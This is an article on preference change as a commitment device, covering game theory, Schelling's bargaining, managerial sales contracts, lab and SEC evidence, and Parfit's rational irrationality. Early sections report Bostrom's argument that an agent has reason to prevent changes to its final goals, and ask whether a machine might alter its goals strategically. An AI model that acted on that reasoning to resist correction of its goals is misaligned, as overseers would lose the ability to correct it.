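# Changing one's own preferences as a commitment device

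## Why an agent might want to have different preferences

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, a commitment device is anything that makes an agent certain or likely to take a future action that would otherwise not be in the agent's interest at the time. A contract with a penalty clause is one example, and a change in the agent's preferences can work the same way. Someone who comes to enjoy revenge will take it even when they lose more than they gain by it. People who know this may avoid quarrelling with them, which is probably what the person wanted even before they enjoyed revenge.

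Economists have studied preference change as a commitment device in firms, in bargaining and in models of evolution, and some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine might alter its own goals for the same reason. The agent's original preferences, those it had before the change, are the standard for judging whether the change was a good idea. Its adopted preferences govern what it does afterwards. Much also depends on observability, the degree to which others can tell, before they act, which preferences the agent has.

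### The ordinary reason to keep one's goals

An agent normally has good reason not to let its goals change. Suppose a woman wants above all to see the river in her town clean, and someone offers her a pill that would make her indifferent to the river and passionate about chess. She has to judge the pill by her current goals, and by those it looks bad, because the town would lose a campaigner and the river would stay dirty. She might be perfectly happy as a chess player, but that happiness counts only as far as she cares about it now.

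The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Final goals are the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which change often. The woman, for example, can drop her petition and start a lawsuit when she learns that nobody reads petitions.

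Some philosophers think this claims too much. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality, or taking the means to one's ends, does not require an agent to keep its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, that goal is no longer one of its ends, so the agent is not failing to pursue anything it wants. One can reply that the woman still has her goal while she is deciding whether to take the pill. The dispute is about whether dropping a goal is irrational. Both sides can agree that keeping a goal normally helps an agent achieve it, and both can ask how well a given change serves the agent's earlier goals.

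Bostrom lists several exceptions to the claim that agents normally have reason to keep their goals. The relevant one here arises when others can perceive an agent's goals and treat the agent accordingly. The case for keeping one's goals rests on the assumption that others will behave the same way whether or not the agent changes. If they would treat the changed agent differently, changing its goals may serve the agent's current goals better than keeping them.

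### A game in which the change pays

Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions. Row's payoff comes first in each cell, and it measures Row's original preferences.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

A player's best reply is the action that best serves their preferences, given what the others do. Row's best reply to Left is Down (1 beats 0), and Row's best reply to Right is also Down (4 beats 3). Column can work this out, so Column expects Down and plays Left, getting 2 instead of 0. Row ends up with 1. Down and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best reply to the others. Row would much prefer that Column played Right, whichever action Row took, but Row doesn't control Column's choice.

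Now suppose Row comes to prefer Up, and Column sees this. Column's best reply to Up is Right, so Row gets 3 instead of 1. Row is better off by its original preferences, even though Up is the worse action under those preferences whatever Column does. Column gets 2 whether or not Row's preferences change.

If Column does not see that Row's preferences have changed, Column plays Left as before, Row plays Up, and Row gets 0, which is less than the 1 Row would have got without changing. If Column does see the change, Row gets 3. Row therefore benefits from the change only if Column knows about it.

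### Why not keep the old goals and just act differently?

Row's gain comes from Column playing Right, which Column does only if it expects Row to play Up. Deciding to play Up, or announcing it, is not enough if Row keeps its original preferences. Once Column has moved, or has settled on Right, Row would get 3 from Up and 4 from Down, so it would go back to Down. Column foresees this and stays with Left. If Row adopts the new preferences, it no longer wants to go back to Down once Column has chosen Right.

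Game theorists call a threat or a promise credible when others have good reason to think the speaker will carry it out. It is empty when carrying it out would be against the speaker's interest at the time and everyone knows it. Row's announcement is an empty promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, distinguishes commitment from credibility. An actor commits by binding itself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Row gets 0 from an unseen change of preferences because the change commits Row without making the commitment credible. If Row were believed without being committed, it would get 4, since Column would play Right and Row would answer with Down. Judged by its original preferences, Row therefore does better by mimicry,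 showing the signs of a preference without having it, than by a real change. This gives Column reason to be suspicious of any change it cannot check.

However, an agent may be able to commit without changing its preferences. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) includes a theorem about a "resolute" player, who plans to keep a contract and then treats that plan as binding. If the contract is good for both sides and the other player can predict the resolute player's conduct, the other player accepts and both gain, without outside enforcement or new goals. The idea follows the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization". The prediction might rest on past conduct or, between two AI agents, on one simulating the other.

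By the same reasoning, a resolute and predictable Row could get 3 without changing its preferences. Row needs only a reliable disposition to play Up that Column can detect, and a new preference is one way to have it. But a resolute Row still prefers 4 to 3, so Column has to be confident that Row will resist that preference when choosing. If Row really prefers Up, Column doesn't have to worry about Row being tempted.

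### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

The idea that losing freedom of action can be an advantage goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of the book, Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The essay's main example is a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves nothing, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Any price above $16,000 then costs the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth, so the buyer really would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling adds that the device is "a needless surrender of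 flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. Row's 0 illustrates the same problem.

The seller can try to undo a buyer's bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A change in the buyer's own tastes avoids this problem because no third party can release the buyer from it. However, a certified bet is far easier to show to a sceptical seller than a state of mind.

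The change in preferences only has to be large enough to make the tempting action worse than the alternative. Schelling works through a game in which a player attaches a penalty to the tempting action, and the commitment holds only if the penalty is greater than 2. With a smaller penalty, the other side can tell that the player will give in anyway. In the game above, Down beats Up by exactly 1 in each column, so Row only needs a distaste for Down worth slightly more than 1.

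Schelling also observes that the power to commit oneself is equivalent to having the first move. If Row could play Up first, irreversibly and in plain view, Column would answer with Right and Row would collect 3 with its original preferences intact. Changing preferences matters when an agent cannot go first, or when its action has to wait for what the other side does. Threats are an example of the second case. Schelling uses "threat" to mean a statement that, if the other party misbehaves, one will do something one would then plainly prefer not to do. His example is a person who threatens to blow up both parties unless the other closes the window. Nobody would believe this threat unless the speaker had somehow arranged to have no choice.

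He contrasts this with a warning, where the speaker would want to act anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that the police are on their way. Someone who changes their own incentives and then tells the other side has, in effect, turned a threat into a warning. Changing one's preferences works the same way. Reinhard Selten later formalized these ideas about credible threats, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Schelling's 2005 award.

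### When the other side's reply moves the right way

Having different preferences can help an agent only when its results depend on other agents. The first lesson of Alger and Weibull's survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (2018), is that in a pure decision problem, an agent does worse if its preferences lead it away from its own material payoff (its objective gain in money, profit or offspring). For example, a hiker alone on a mountain gains nothing by coming to prefer the wrong path.

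Changing one's preferences can also fail to help when another player sees the change and responds to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers Alger and Weibull use, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If one player visibly comes to love cooperating, the other still does better by defecting, getting 4 rather than 2, so the player who changed gets 0 instead of 1. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), which builds on the economist Ludovic Renou's model of games with commitments, likewise notes that no one-sided commitment will bring about mutual cooperation in this game. The commitments it considers are unconditional. A visible preference for returning like for like can work if the other player moves first, because that player then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

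When two agents each choose how much to do, it matters whether one doing more leads the other to do more or less. In the standard terms, from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), actions are strategic complements if the best reply to a rival doing more is to do more, and strategic substitutes if it is to do less. Alger's *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2022) gives an example of substitutes in which two people fish the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first gets a payoff of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The first person's best reply is 5 − *y*/4, so each fishes a little less when the other fishes more. In equilibrium, both choose an effort of 4 and get a payoff of 16.

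Alger then makes one of them spiteful, so that this fisher's preferences subtract half the neighbour's payoff from their own. The spiteful fisher's effort rises to about 4.52. The neighbour, who can see the spite, cuts back to about 3.87, and the spiteful fisher's payoff rises to 16.02. If the neighbour hadn't noticed the spite and had stayed at 4, the spiteful fisher's effort would have been 4.5 and their payoff 15.75, by the same formulas. As in the small game, the changed preferences help only if the other player notices them. With this degree of spite, the loss from going unnoticed is about ten times the gain from being noticed.

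When actions are complements, one side doing more leads the other to do more too. In a joint project where each person's work makes the other's more productive, one person's visible enthusiasm leads a partner to work harder, so a generous person can end up better off.

### Three routes to different preferences

An agent can commit itself to an action by changing its own preferences, as when Row comes to prefer Up. The commitment is strong because Row no longer wants to go back. It is dangerous for the same reason, since Row will keep playing Up even if Up stops being useful. Schelling went further, remarking that a rational player might do well in certain games to destroy its own rationality.

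An agent can also use strategic delegation, in which a principal, whose interests are at stake, hands the decision to someone with different preferences to change how rivals behave. Schelling gives the example of car insurance. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen settling out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. His 1960 book also includes a small game in which Row moves second and gets 1 if it makes the move itself. If Row hands the move to a third party who always prefers the top row, Column gives way, and Row keeps 3 after giving the third party 2 from its winnings.

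The handover has to be irreversible, though, because the principal still has the original preferences and would want to take the decision back once Column had moved. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, credits Schelling with first recognising the value of committing to objectives other than profit, an idea economists later applied to managers' pay.

The last route is selection rather than choice. Economists study it with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoff, and material payoff determines which preferences spread. In a large population of Rows, a few might be born with a visible taste for Up. They get 3 whenever they meet a Column, while the rest get 1, so the taste for Up spreads. No individual here replaced its original preferences, so success is measured by material payoff instead of by those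 preferences. Alger and Weibull attribute such results to the power of commitment and cite Schelling for it, although no one in such a population chose to commit.

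## Firms that pay managers for sales instead of profit

The owners of a large company rarely decide how much it produces or what it charges. They leave that to managers, whose pay they set by contract. An owner who cares only about profit can therefore pay a manager to pursue something else, such as sales. This is strategic delegation, with the owner as principal and the manager as delegate. The owner's preference for profit is the original preference, and the preference for whatever the contract rewards is the adopted one.

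Three papers from the 1980s worked out when an owner gains by paying managers for sales instead of profit. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that when firms' results depend on one another, the firms that aim at profit don't necessarily earn the most. In Vickers' example, a firm is considering entering a market that another firm has to itself. Entry is profitable only if the incumbent doesn't fight back. Once the newcomer has entered, an incumbent that cares about profit will share the market, because fighting costs more. The newcomer can predict this, so it enters. But if the incumbent's managers visibly care about market share and would rather fight, the newcomer stays out and the incumbent keeps its monopoly.

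Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) study firms already in the market. Their models have two stages. First, each owner chooses a pay contract, and everyone sees both contracts. Then the managers compete, each trying to earn as much as possible under their own contract. The owners want profit throughout, and they choose contracts by predicting how the managers will compete.

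### How the contract changes the manager's aims

Suppose a contract puts a weight *w* on profit and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, on revenue. Profit is revenue minus cost, so the manager's pay rises and falls with

*w* × (revenue − cost) + (1 − *w*) × revenue = revenue − *w* × cost.

The manager counts all the revenue but only a fraction *w* of the cost. If a unit costs 40 to make and *w* is 0.7, the manager acts as if it cost 28. The manager will therefore make an extra unit that adds 30 to revenue, although the owner loses 10 on it.

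A manager maximises profit when the weight on profit is 1 and revenue alone when it is 0. The weight can also be greater than 1, in which case revenue counts against the manager, who then acts as if units cost more than they do.

### Two firms that choose how much to make

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make.

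If a manager acts as if the unit cost were *k*, and the rival makes *q* units, the manager's best reply is to make (100 − *k* − *q*)/2 units. The manager makes half a unit less for each extra unit the rival makes, so the quantities are strategic substitutes. When both managers maximise profit, *k* is 40 for each and both make 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm earns a profit of 20 per unit, or 400 overall.

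Suppose one owner changes the contract while the rival's manager still maximises profit. By adjusting the weight, the owner can get their own manager to produce any quantity *x*, and the rival's manager will respond by producing (60 − *x*)/2. The owner's profit is then *x* × (30 − *x*/2), which is greatest when *x* is 30. The rival cuts back to 15 and the price falls to 55, so the owner earns 450 and the rival 225. To produce 30 units, the owner's manager must act as if each unit costs 25, which requires a weight of 25/40, or 0.625.

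This is the result the owner would get by moving first. Like Row, though, the owner would be tempted to go back on the commitment, because once the rival has settled on 15 units, producing 22.5 would earn the owner about 506. The sales contract therefore works only if the owner can't privately cancel it.

The contract also works as a commitment only if the rival can see it. If the owner chose a weight of 0.625 but the rival's manager didn't know and still made 20 units, the owner's manager would make 27.5 units. The firm would then earn about 344, which is 56 less than with an ordinary profit contract. The economist Michael Katz argued in 1991 that secret contracts have no commitment value.

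Against a rival who maximises profit, any weight between 0.25 and 1 earns more than 400, so the owner doesn't have to get the weight exactly right. But a manager who cared only about revenue would make nearly 47 units. The rival would cut its output to fewer than 7 units, but the firm's profit would still fall to 311. In *Sales or Profits*, Brady (2025) studies a version in which managers choose for themselves whether to pursue only profit or only sales.

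### When both owners do it

The rival's owner can make the same calculation. In this market, an owner's best weight is 0.875 minus a quarter of the rival's weight, or 0.625 if the rival's weight is 1. The two owners' choices are best replies to each other when both weights are 0.7. Each manager then makes 24 units, as if each unit cost 28. The price is 52 and each firm earns 288.

The table shows the profits if each owner has only two contracts to choose from. The first owner's profit comes first in each cell.

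| | Rival's weight is 1 (profit only) | Rival's weight is 0.7 (profit and sales) |
|---|---|---|
| **Own weight is 1** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Own weight is 0.7** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pays for profit only, an owner gets 448 with the sales contract and 400 without it. If the rival pays for sales too, the owner gets 288 with the sales contract and 256 without it. Both owners therefore choose the sales contract, and each earns 112 less than if neither had. Customers benefit because total output rises from 40 to 48 and the price falls from 60 to 52. Sklivas's general result is that quantity competition between such managers is closer to perfect competition than ordinary Cournot competition is.

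If neither firm could see the other's contract, neither owner would have a reason to pay for sales, and both would earn 400. Making contracts visible helps each owner, given what the other does, but leaves the pair worse off. The owners could avoid this loss if each contract could depend on the other, but such contracts aren't possible in this model.

The bonus is smaller in a market with many firms, because each firm has less influence over the rest and so gains less from a tough manager. By the same arithmetic as above, ten identical firms in this market would each choose a weight of about 0.87. Fershtman and Judd also found that owners depart less from pure profit contracts when costs are uncertain as they write the contract, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

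The dilemma may also depend on who writes the contract. In the standard model the owner dictates it. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain over their contracts and found that both firms can end up maximising profit, depending on the managers' bargaining power and how different the products are.

### Two firms that choose their prices

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities, which economists call Bertrand competition. Each firm sells 75 − 2 × (its own price) + (the rival's price), and each unit costs 20 to make. A manager who acts as if the unit cost were *k* does best by charging (75 + rival's price + 2*k*)/4. If the rival charges 1 more, the manager charges 0.25 more, so the prices are strategic complements.

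When both managers maximise profit, each charges 38.33 and each firm earns about 672. If one owner instead offers the sales contract from the previous market, with a weight of 0.7, that owner's manager lowers the price to 35.13. The rival's manager responds by lowering the rival's price to 37.53, and the profit of the owner who offered the contract falls to about 640.

The owner does better by penalising sales. If the rival's weight stays at 1, the owner's best weight is about 1.12. The manager then charges 39.64, the rival's manager responds with an increase to 38.66, and the owner's profit rises to about 675. The rival's profit rises to about 696, because its competitor now charges more and the rival still undercuts it slightly. If both owners choose their best contracts, both weights are 1.125. Each manager acts as if units cost 22.50 and charges 40, and each firm earns 700.

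This time the owners face no dilemma, because each gains from the other's contract as well as from their own, while customers pay higher prices. Sklivas describes the outcome as closer to collusion than ordinary price competition is. It is still some way short of full collusion, in which the two firms would fix their prices together at 47.50 and earn about 756 each.

### Why the sign flips

In both markets, an owner gains when the rival backs off by making less or charging more. When actions are substitutes, the rival backs off if the owner's firm becomes more aggressive, so the owner wants a manager who cares more about sales than a profit maximiser does. When actions are complements, the rival backs off only if the owner's firm does too, so the owner wants a manager who is less aggressive than a profit maximiser.

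In both markets, an owner gains by giving the manager a goal somewhat different from profit, because a small move away from the profit-maximising choice loses little and the rival's reaction more than makes up for it. In the quantity market, if an owner's output rises from 20 to 21 while the rival stays at 20, profit falls only from 400 to 399. But the rival's manager responds by making half a unit less, which raises the owner's profit to 409.50. In the price market, an owner whose firm charges 1 more than the profit-maximising price loses about 2 if the rival doesn't react. When the rival responds by charging 0.25 more, the owner ends up about 3 ahead.

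A manager's visible taste for sales raises the firm's profit when firms compete on quantity and lowers it when they compete on price, so an owner has to know which kind of market the firm is in.

The direction of the change always depends on how the rival competes, but its effect on customers depends on what the contracts can reward. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) models owners who pay managers based on a mix of their own firm's profit and the rival's. When the products are substitutes, owners put a negative weight on the rival's profit if the firms compete on quantity, which makes managers want to hurt the rival, and a positive weight if they compete on price. With these contracts, the final prices and quantities are the same whether the firms compete on price or quantity.

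Without delegation, price competition is fiercer than quantity competition. The owners' contracts make price competition milder and quantity competition fiercer, until both lead to the same price. In the price market above, Miller and Pazgal's formula gives a price of about 40.63 whether managers choose prices or quantities. With profit-maximising managers, the price would be 38.33 if they chose prices and 42 if they chose quantities.

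### Students as owners and managers

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the quantity model in a laboratory in Berlin. Their market is the worked example above with the cost taken out, so the price is 60 minus total output and units cost nothing to make. The sales contract credits the manager with an extra 12 per unit. A weight of 0.7 gives the same bonus when units cost 40, so the predicted outputs and profits are the same as in that example.

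Each of 72 students played either an owner or a manager for a whole session of 15 "years". At the start of each year, the two owners in a market each chose a profit contract or a sales contract for their manager, and all four participants saw both choices. The managers then chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. Huck and colleagues kept the same two firms together in some sessions and reshuffled the firms every year in others. In most sessions, managers chose an output four times a year, to give them time to learn. After disappointing results, the experimenters added sessions with reshuffled firms and a single output choice per year, to test the theory under the most favorable conditions.

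Owners rarely chose the sales contract, although the theory predicts that they always would. When managers chose output four times, owners picked it in 17.8% of cases if the same firms stayed together and 16.1% if the groupings changed each year. When managers chose output once and the groupings changed each year, the share was 26.7%. In both designs with four output choices, the sales contract became less common as the session went on, and in the one with changing groupings, no owner picked it in the last five years.

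The owners had a good reason. The working-paper version, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), gives the average profits that owners actually earned under each pair of contracts. The theoretical figures are slightly rounded, as they were for the students.

| Owner's profit | Theory | Same rival, four choices a year | New rival yearly, four choices | New rival yearly, one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
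| Both use the profit contract | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Sales contract against profit contract | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Profit contract against sales contract | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Both use the sales contract | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

In theory, an owner who switches to the sales contract while the rival keeps the profit contract raises their earnings from 400 to 450. In the sessions with a fixed rival, such an owner's earnings fell from 416 to 293. In every design, the profit contract earned more on average whatever the rival's owner did, so owners did not face the dilemma that the theory predicts.

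This happened because the managers didn't choose the predicted output. A manager with a profit contract who faced one with a sales contract should have cut back to 16 units, but these managers made between 20.6 and 23 on average. The managers with sales contracts should have used their advantage to make 28 units, but made between 23.9 and 26.3.

In the payoff tables that the students saw, the manager with the sales contract would get 67 points and the one with the profit contract 33 if both followed the theory. By making 20 units instead of 16, the manager with the profit contract would lower their own score by 2 points, to 31, and the rival's by 12, to 55. Huck and colleagues think these managers disliked being behind and were willing to give up points to narrow the gap, as people in many other experiments have been. It also made sense for the manager with the sales contract to hold back,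 because the best reply to a rival who made 24 units was to make 24 as well.

Huck and colleagues accept that the owners were partly cooperating, as people often do in a prisoner's dilemma, because owners were already choosing the profit contract often at the start. But cooperation in such experiments usually declines with time, and here it mostly grew or held steady. The owners also didn't need goodwill towards each other to prefer the contract that earned them more.

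Only 13 of the observed contract pairings had a sales contract on both sides, so the bottom row of the table is not very reliable. The firms were also identical, which makes unequal pay look unfair. Huck and colleagues suggest that the theory might predict behavior better when firms have different costs, because some inequality is then unavoidable. Still, the strategy failed in this experiment even though the contracts were perfectly visible, apparently because the managers cared about more than their own pay.

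### What American firms did after 2006

The idea can also be tested on real companies, because a change in the law made their contracts easier to see. In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, began to require listed firms to explain how they set their top executives' pay, including which performance measures they used and what executives would get for reaching a target. Before that, firms had to publish the amounts, but few gave such details. In *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, Bloomfield (2021) found that after the rule, large firms in industries where firms compete on quantity added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' contracts.

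A few firms published their contracts voluntarily before 2006. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield 2018), the dissertation behind the article, argues that rivals had little reason to believe these disclosures. Earlier research had found that firms routinely departed from the pay plans they announced. A pay consultant told Bloomfield that boards used to give discretionary bonuses much more freely, and that after 2006 they had to explain publicly any departure from the announced plan. In the model's terms, the rule made contracts harder to undo as well as easier to see.

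The dissertation covers 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and records whether any of each chief executive's pay depended on a sales target. In industries where firms compete on quantity, about 15% of both the larger and the smaller firms paid their chief executives this way up to 2005. In 2006 the figure rose to 21% for firms with above-median market shares and was 14% for the others. The difference fits the theory, because a small firm can't make its rivals cut back by committing to produce more. Bloomfield found no similar shift in industries where firms compete on price.

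The timing of the increase also suggests that the rule caused it, rather than a general trend toward revenue pay. Firms whose financial year ended in late December had to comply for 2006, and most others a year later. Among large firms in industries where firms compete on quantity, the share with revenue pay rose by about 10 percentage points in 2006 for those that had to comply first, and didn't change for the rest. The following year, it rose by about 12 points for the firms that complied later.

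Bloomfield also checked whether the contracts affected what firms did. Chief executives with a revenue target were about ten times as likely to reach it narrowly as to miss it narrowly, which suggests they cared about it. When a firm adopted revenue pay, its production costs were about 5% higher relative to its assets, a sign that it was producing more. In quantity-competing industries, firms spent less on production when their rivals' published contracts relied more heavily on revenue. Contracts from before the rule showed no such link. Something that changed both pay and production could have produced these correlations, but they fit the model's predictions.

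According to the 2021 article, production spending rose and profit margins fell in the same period. In the worked example where firms choose quantities, visible contracts likewise cut each firm's profit from 400 to 288. Regulators introduced the rule to help investors see how boards paid executives. If the strategic account is right, it also made some of those investors' companies compete harder and earn less.

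### Other reasons to pay for revenue

Firms can have reasons unrelated to rivals for tying pay to revenue. In *Compensation Disclosures and Strategic Commitment*, a 2021 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Bloomfield describes the usual view of executive pay, in which owners can't watch everything a manager does and use pay to reward useful work. Costs are often partly outside a manager's control. If fuel prices double, a bonus based on revenue doesn't punish the chief executive for bad luck, as one based on profit would.

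This is probably a common motive. Bloomfield, Gipper and colleagues (2020) found that most of the variation in executive bonus measures comes from choices between different lines of the income statement, and that these lines differ mainly in which costs they leave out. If costs had become less predictable around 2006 for large firms that compete on quantity, boards might have turned to revenue for this reason alone. Bloomfield reasoned that such a shift would probably also have changed how much of executives' pay was at risk, but found no sign of this.

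Another possible explanation is better disclosure. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) point to a dramatic increase in the disclosure of performance targets after 2006. Some firms may already have had revenue targets and begun to report them only when the law required it. Bloomfield left out filings that were too vague to classify, about 8% of the sample, but a firm could have described part of its pay plan clearly and omitted the rest. The best evidence against this explanation is that pay based on earnings or cash flow didn't show the same pattern. If the rule had only revealed existing contracts, it should have revealed those targets at the same firms too.

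Publication also let boards read and copy one another's contracts, which could spread revenue pay without any strategic purpose. But it isn't obvious why only large firms in industries where firms compete on quantity would copy them. Firms with December year-ends may also differ from other firms in ways that affected how they responded to the rule.

All of these comparisons rely on sorting industries into those that compete on quantity and those that compete on price, which is notoriously hard. Bloomfield used three methods, based on estimates from firms' profits and sales, investment in plant and equipment, and spending on advertising and research. They often disagree. Retail, for example, counts as price-competing on the first method and quantity-competing on the other two. It is reassuring that the main results hold with all three, but the methods disagree so often that each must misclassify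 a fair number of industries.

The data also record only whether a chief executive had any revenue-based pay, because filings from before the rule don't reliably show how much weight revenue was given. The study can therefore support the prediction that visible contracts lead large firms to reward sales, but it can't test whether owners chose weights close to those in the model.

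## Victims who are known to take revenge

A company's owner can hire a manager with different aims, but someone facing a robber can only change their own. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) describes a man who does this within seconds, in a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the robber doesn't get the gold in five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one. If the man gives in, the robber still has a reason to kill the family before he leaves, because they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it.

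The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to write down the robber's number plate.

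Taking the drug was the right choice by the man's original preferences. He might hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and the danger from the robber was much greater. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and that any plausible theory of rationality has to allow for this. He calls such a choice "rational irrationality", and still considers the man's behaviour under the drug irrational.

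The drug protects the man only because the robber can tell that he has taken it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that the man would do even better to just appear mad. To rule this out, Parfit supposes that the robber could tell he was pretending, perhaps because the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes.

### Is it rational to act on the new preferences?

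David Gauthier agreed that the man should take the drug but, as Parfit reports, thought the man's later behaviour was also rational. In his view, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. He also argued that the mad behaviour directly benefits the man, since it convinces the robber that threats are useless.

Parfit replies with a slightly different story, in which the robber sees the man drink the drug and already knows what it does, so the man no longer needs to convince him by how he behaves. If the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he loses them and gains nothing. Gauthier's view still implies that burning them is rational, because the act comes from a state of mind that is worth having. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

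In the 1980s, Gauthier argued that it could be rational to carry out a threat that had failed to deter. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he withdrew much of this defence, using the example of two farmers who share a lane. One threatens to stop maintaining the lane if her neighbour does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer without a decent road, which is worse for her than if she had never made the threat. By contrast, a farmer who gets help with her harvest by promising to help in return is still better off, after keeping the promise, than if she had never made it. Gauthier therefore thinks it is rational to keep such a promise, but not normally to carry out a failed threat.

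Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a policy. Suppose a firm retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but Gauthier considers it rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. He doesn't extend the exception to what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat once would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could do good. By this reasoning, a shopkeeper whose reputation for revenge has kept thieves away for years can rationally go after one who came anyway, unless doing so would probably get the shopkeeper killed.

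Both philosophers accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like this. Their dispute about the later act still matters in practice, because Gauthier thinks rational people cannot sincerely intend to do something they expect to have no good reason to do. Someone with ordinary preferences who accepted his 1994 argument could not seriously threaten a ruinous revenge, but someone who has come to want revenge for its own sake can do so without first settling whether taking revenge is rational.

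### How often attackers have to notice

The drug makes threats useless. A taste for revenge protects people differently, because anyone who attacks them can expect to be harmed in return. But a vengeful person who is attacked anyway will lose more by retaliating.

Suppose a victim loses *d* when attacked and a further *r* if they retaliate. Retaliation hurts attackers enough that they avoid anyone they recognise as vengeful, but they attack everyone else. They recognise a vengeful person with probability *p*.

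A mild victim always suffers the attack and loses *d*. A vengeful victim loses nothing if the attacker recognises them, and *d* + *r* if not, so their average loss is (1 − *p*)(*d* + *r*). This is smaller than *d* only if

*p* > *r*/(*d* + *r*).

If *d* is 2 and *r* is 1, attackers must recognise a vengeful victim more than a third of the time. The calculation leaves out the satisfaction of revenge because the victim didn't want revenge before the change. It is the same for a person, firm or machine that has added a desire for revenge to its goals.

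Some attackers will attack whatever they see, because they are drunk, desperate or not paying attention. If a share *e* of attackers are like this, a vengeful victim escapes attack with probability *p*(1 − *e*), and the condition becomes

*p*(1 − *e*) > *r*/(*d* + *r*).

The table gives the vengeful victim's average loss when *d* is 2 and *r* is 1. A mild victim loses 2 in every case.

| Chance that attackers recognise a vengeful victim | All attackers heed the signs | One attacker in five ignores them |
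|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 2.52 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

If one attacker in five ignores the signs, a taste for revenge benefits the victim only when the chance of recognition is above about 0.42, instead of 0.33. If two-thirds or more of attackers ignore them, it doesn't benefit the victim even if everyone can see it.

In another of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that would kill them both. By threatening to set it off, he makes the other his slave. The slave then becomes visibly disposed to ignore all threats, which ends the slavery because threatening him is now pointless. But the bomb's owner forgets this for a moment and threatens to set it off unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and the bomb kills them both. The islander ignores threats instead of taking revenge, but a careless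 attacker poses the same kind of risk to people who are known to take revenge. If *r* is a hundred times *d*, the change is a bad bet when even one attacker in a hundred is careless, however visible the change is.

The formula also assumes that attackers ignore the chance that a victim who shows no sign of vengefulness is vengeful anyway. Suppose half of all victims are vengeful and attackers recognise half of those. Out of every hundred victims, 75 show no sign, and 25 of these are vengeful. An attacker who works this out knows that a harmless-looking victim will retaliate one time in three. If the harm from retaliation is more than three times the gain from an attack, the attacker will leave everyone alone. Mild people are then as safe as vengeful ones, so they have no reason to become vengeful.

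### How much vengeance can last

*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, the other player can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives him 2 and leaves her with −1. A vengeful player who has been cheated then gives up *v* of her own payoff to punish the cheat. She gives up *c* for each unit of harm, so the cheat loses *v*/*c*. Cheating brings in only 1 more than cooperating, so punishment deters a player who knows about it whenever *v* is greater than *c*.

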